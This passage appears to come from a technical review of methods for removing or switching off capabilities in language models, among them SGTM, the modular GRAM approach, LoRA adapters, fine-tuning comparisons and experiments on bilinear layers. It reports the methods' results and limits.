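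SGTM has a further drawback for a developer who wants to keep a full version of the model for trusted users. With the settings used above, the model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%, because most of the learning had to happen in the small reserved part. Looser masks and a larger reserved part reduced this penalty to 30%, but they also made the removal less complete, with a penalty on biology of 88% after deletion.

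*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor designed for this purpose, called GRAM. It adds a small separate module to each feed-forward layer for every capability the developer may want to switch off. Text related to one of these capabilities always trains that capability's module but trains the shared network only some of the time. During training on general text, GRAM sometimes switches on a random module so that the shared network learns to work with or without it.

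Their 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The general text included code in other languages, so the Lisp module is the closest example so far of a coding skill stored in a known place. Switching off modules gave about the same results as training separate models on filtered data, and producing five versions took a fifth of the computation. By contrast, fine-tuning on about half a million tokens mostly reversed MaxEnt, the unlearning method they used for comparison. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, although the largest sizes had only one run each.

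When all the training data was labeled, a simpler approach did about as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone, then added a separate LoRA adapter for each domain, which a developer can leave off. GRAM did better when half the training data had no labels. After removal, its loss on the unwanted domains matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both filtering and LoRA.

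Removing Lisp while keeping Python is also a narrower task than removing all coding while keeping English and mathematics. Roland and colleagues warn that when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with wanted ones, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

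### Fine-tuning on models with separated knowledge

With SGTM, researchers can also test whether overlap between subjects causes collateral damage. Earlier studies compared different forget sets or unlearning methods, so other differences could have explained their results. Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and methods the same and changed the model.

They trained six models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps. Without deleting the biology part from any model, they compared the final-layer activations on biology articles with those on other articles. By three different measures, the two groups of activations moved further apart as the share of SGTM steps grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

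They then applied three fine-tuning methods to every model: weighted gradient ascent, RMU, and a method that trains on retain text while pushing the weights away from their original values. They compared the damage to retained subjects once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which corresponds to an increase of about 50% in perplexity.

| Method | Reduction in damage to retained subjects | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
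|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |
| Pushing the weights away | About 1.3 times | Lower on average, but the errors overlap |

The reductions are for the most separated models, relative to the one trained without SGTM. The evidence is strongest for gradient ascent. RMU did so little damage to retained subjects in every model that a fourfold reduction had little practical value, and the model with 20% SGTM steps did about as well as the most separated ones. For the method that pushes the weights away, the errors overlapped on retained subjects too.

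The neighbouring subjects were medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, and none of the methods trained on them. Separation therefore partly protected subjects outside the retain set, at least under gradient ascent. Since no retain set is complete, this protection may matter more than the gain on the subjects it includes.

Wybitul and colleagues caution that SGTM may have changed properties of the models other than the overlap. It likely affected how well they had learned biology. Shilov and colleagues found that a model trained with SGTM throughout, with the same number of reserved heads and neurons, had learned biology poorly even before deletion. If Wybitul and colleagues' most separated models also started with a higher loss on biology, a rise of 0.4 would have undone less learning in them than in the ordinary model. Some of the fourfold reduction could then be due to an easier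 task.

SGTM also concentrates biology in particular weights, so the experiment doesn't fully distinguish the effect of overlap from the effect of location. But the three methods still did less damage without information about which weights were reserved, so deletion isn't the only approach that benefits from separation. A fair comparison of the two approaches would apply both to the same separated model and include a relearning test, which this experiment didn't have.

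### When separation is possible

Nema and colleagues also tested whether a network's design affects how well its skills separate. They compared ordinary ReLU layers with the bilinear layers of their derivation, which multiply two weighted sums of the input. They split the input into three parts and trained small networks of both kinds to compute

y = x₁ᵀA x₂ + x₂ᵀB x₃,

where A and B are fixed matrices. The first term was the task to forget and the second was the task to keep. Both use x₂, so a network can easily end up with neurons that serve both.

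In the bilinear network, each neuron that remained in use served one task. Pruning could remove nearly all performance on the unwanted task while keeping more than 90% of performance on the other. Most neurons in the ReLU network responded to all three parts of the input, and pruning damaged both tasks at about the same rate.

Fine-tuning showed the same difference. When Nema and colleagues trained the networks only on the task to keep, the bilinear network lost almost all trace of the unwanted task within 500 steps, while the ReLU network retained much of it. With a loss that also penalised performance on the unwanted task, the bilinear network again lost more of that task for each unit of damage to the task to keep. The bilinear network's advantage shrank as the tasks became more complex.

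A ReLU network could use separate neurons for the two terms, so the experiment shows only what training tends to find. But no design can separate two tasks that depend on the same direction. When Nema and colleagues made the tasks identical except for their size, the bilinear network could only weaken the shared signal.

These are toy problems with an exact algebraic structure, and the derivation assumes idealised training. Nema and colleagues don't claim that language or images would separate in the same way. Gated layers, which also multiply two signals, behaved much like bilinear ones in a simpler test. Many language models already use gated layers, including Gemma 2B. Li and colleagues still found neurons in Gemma 2B that respond to both programming keywords and numbers, so a multiplicative design alone is evidently not enough to keep coding and mathematics apart.
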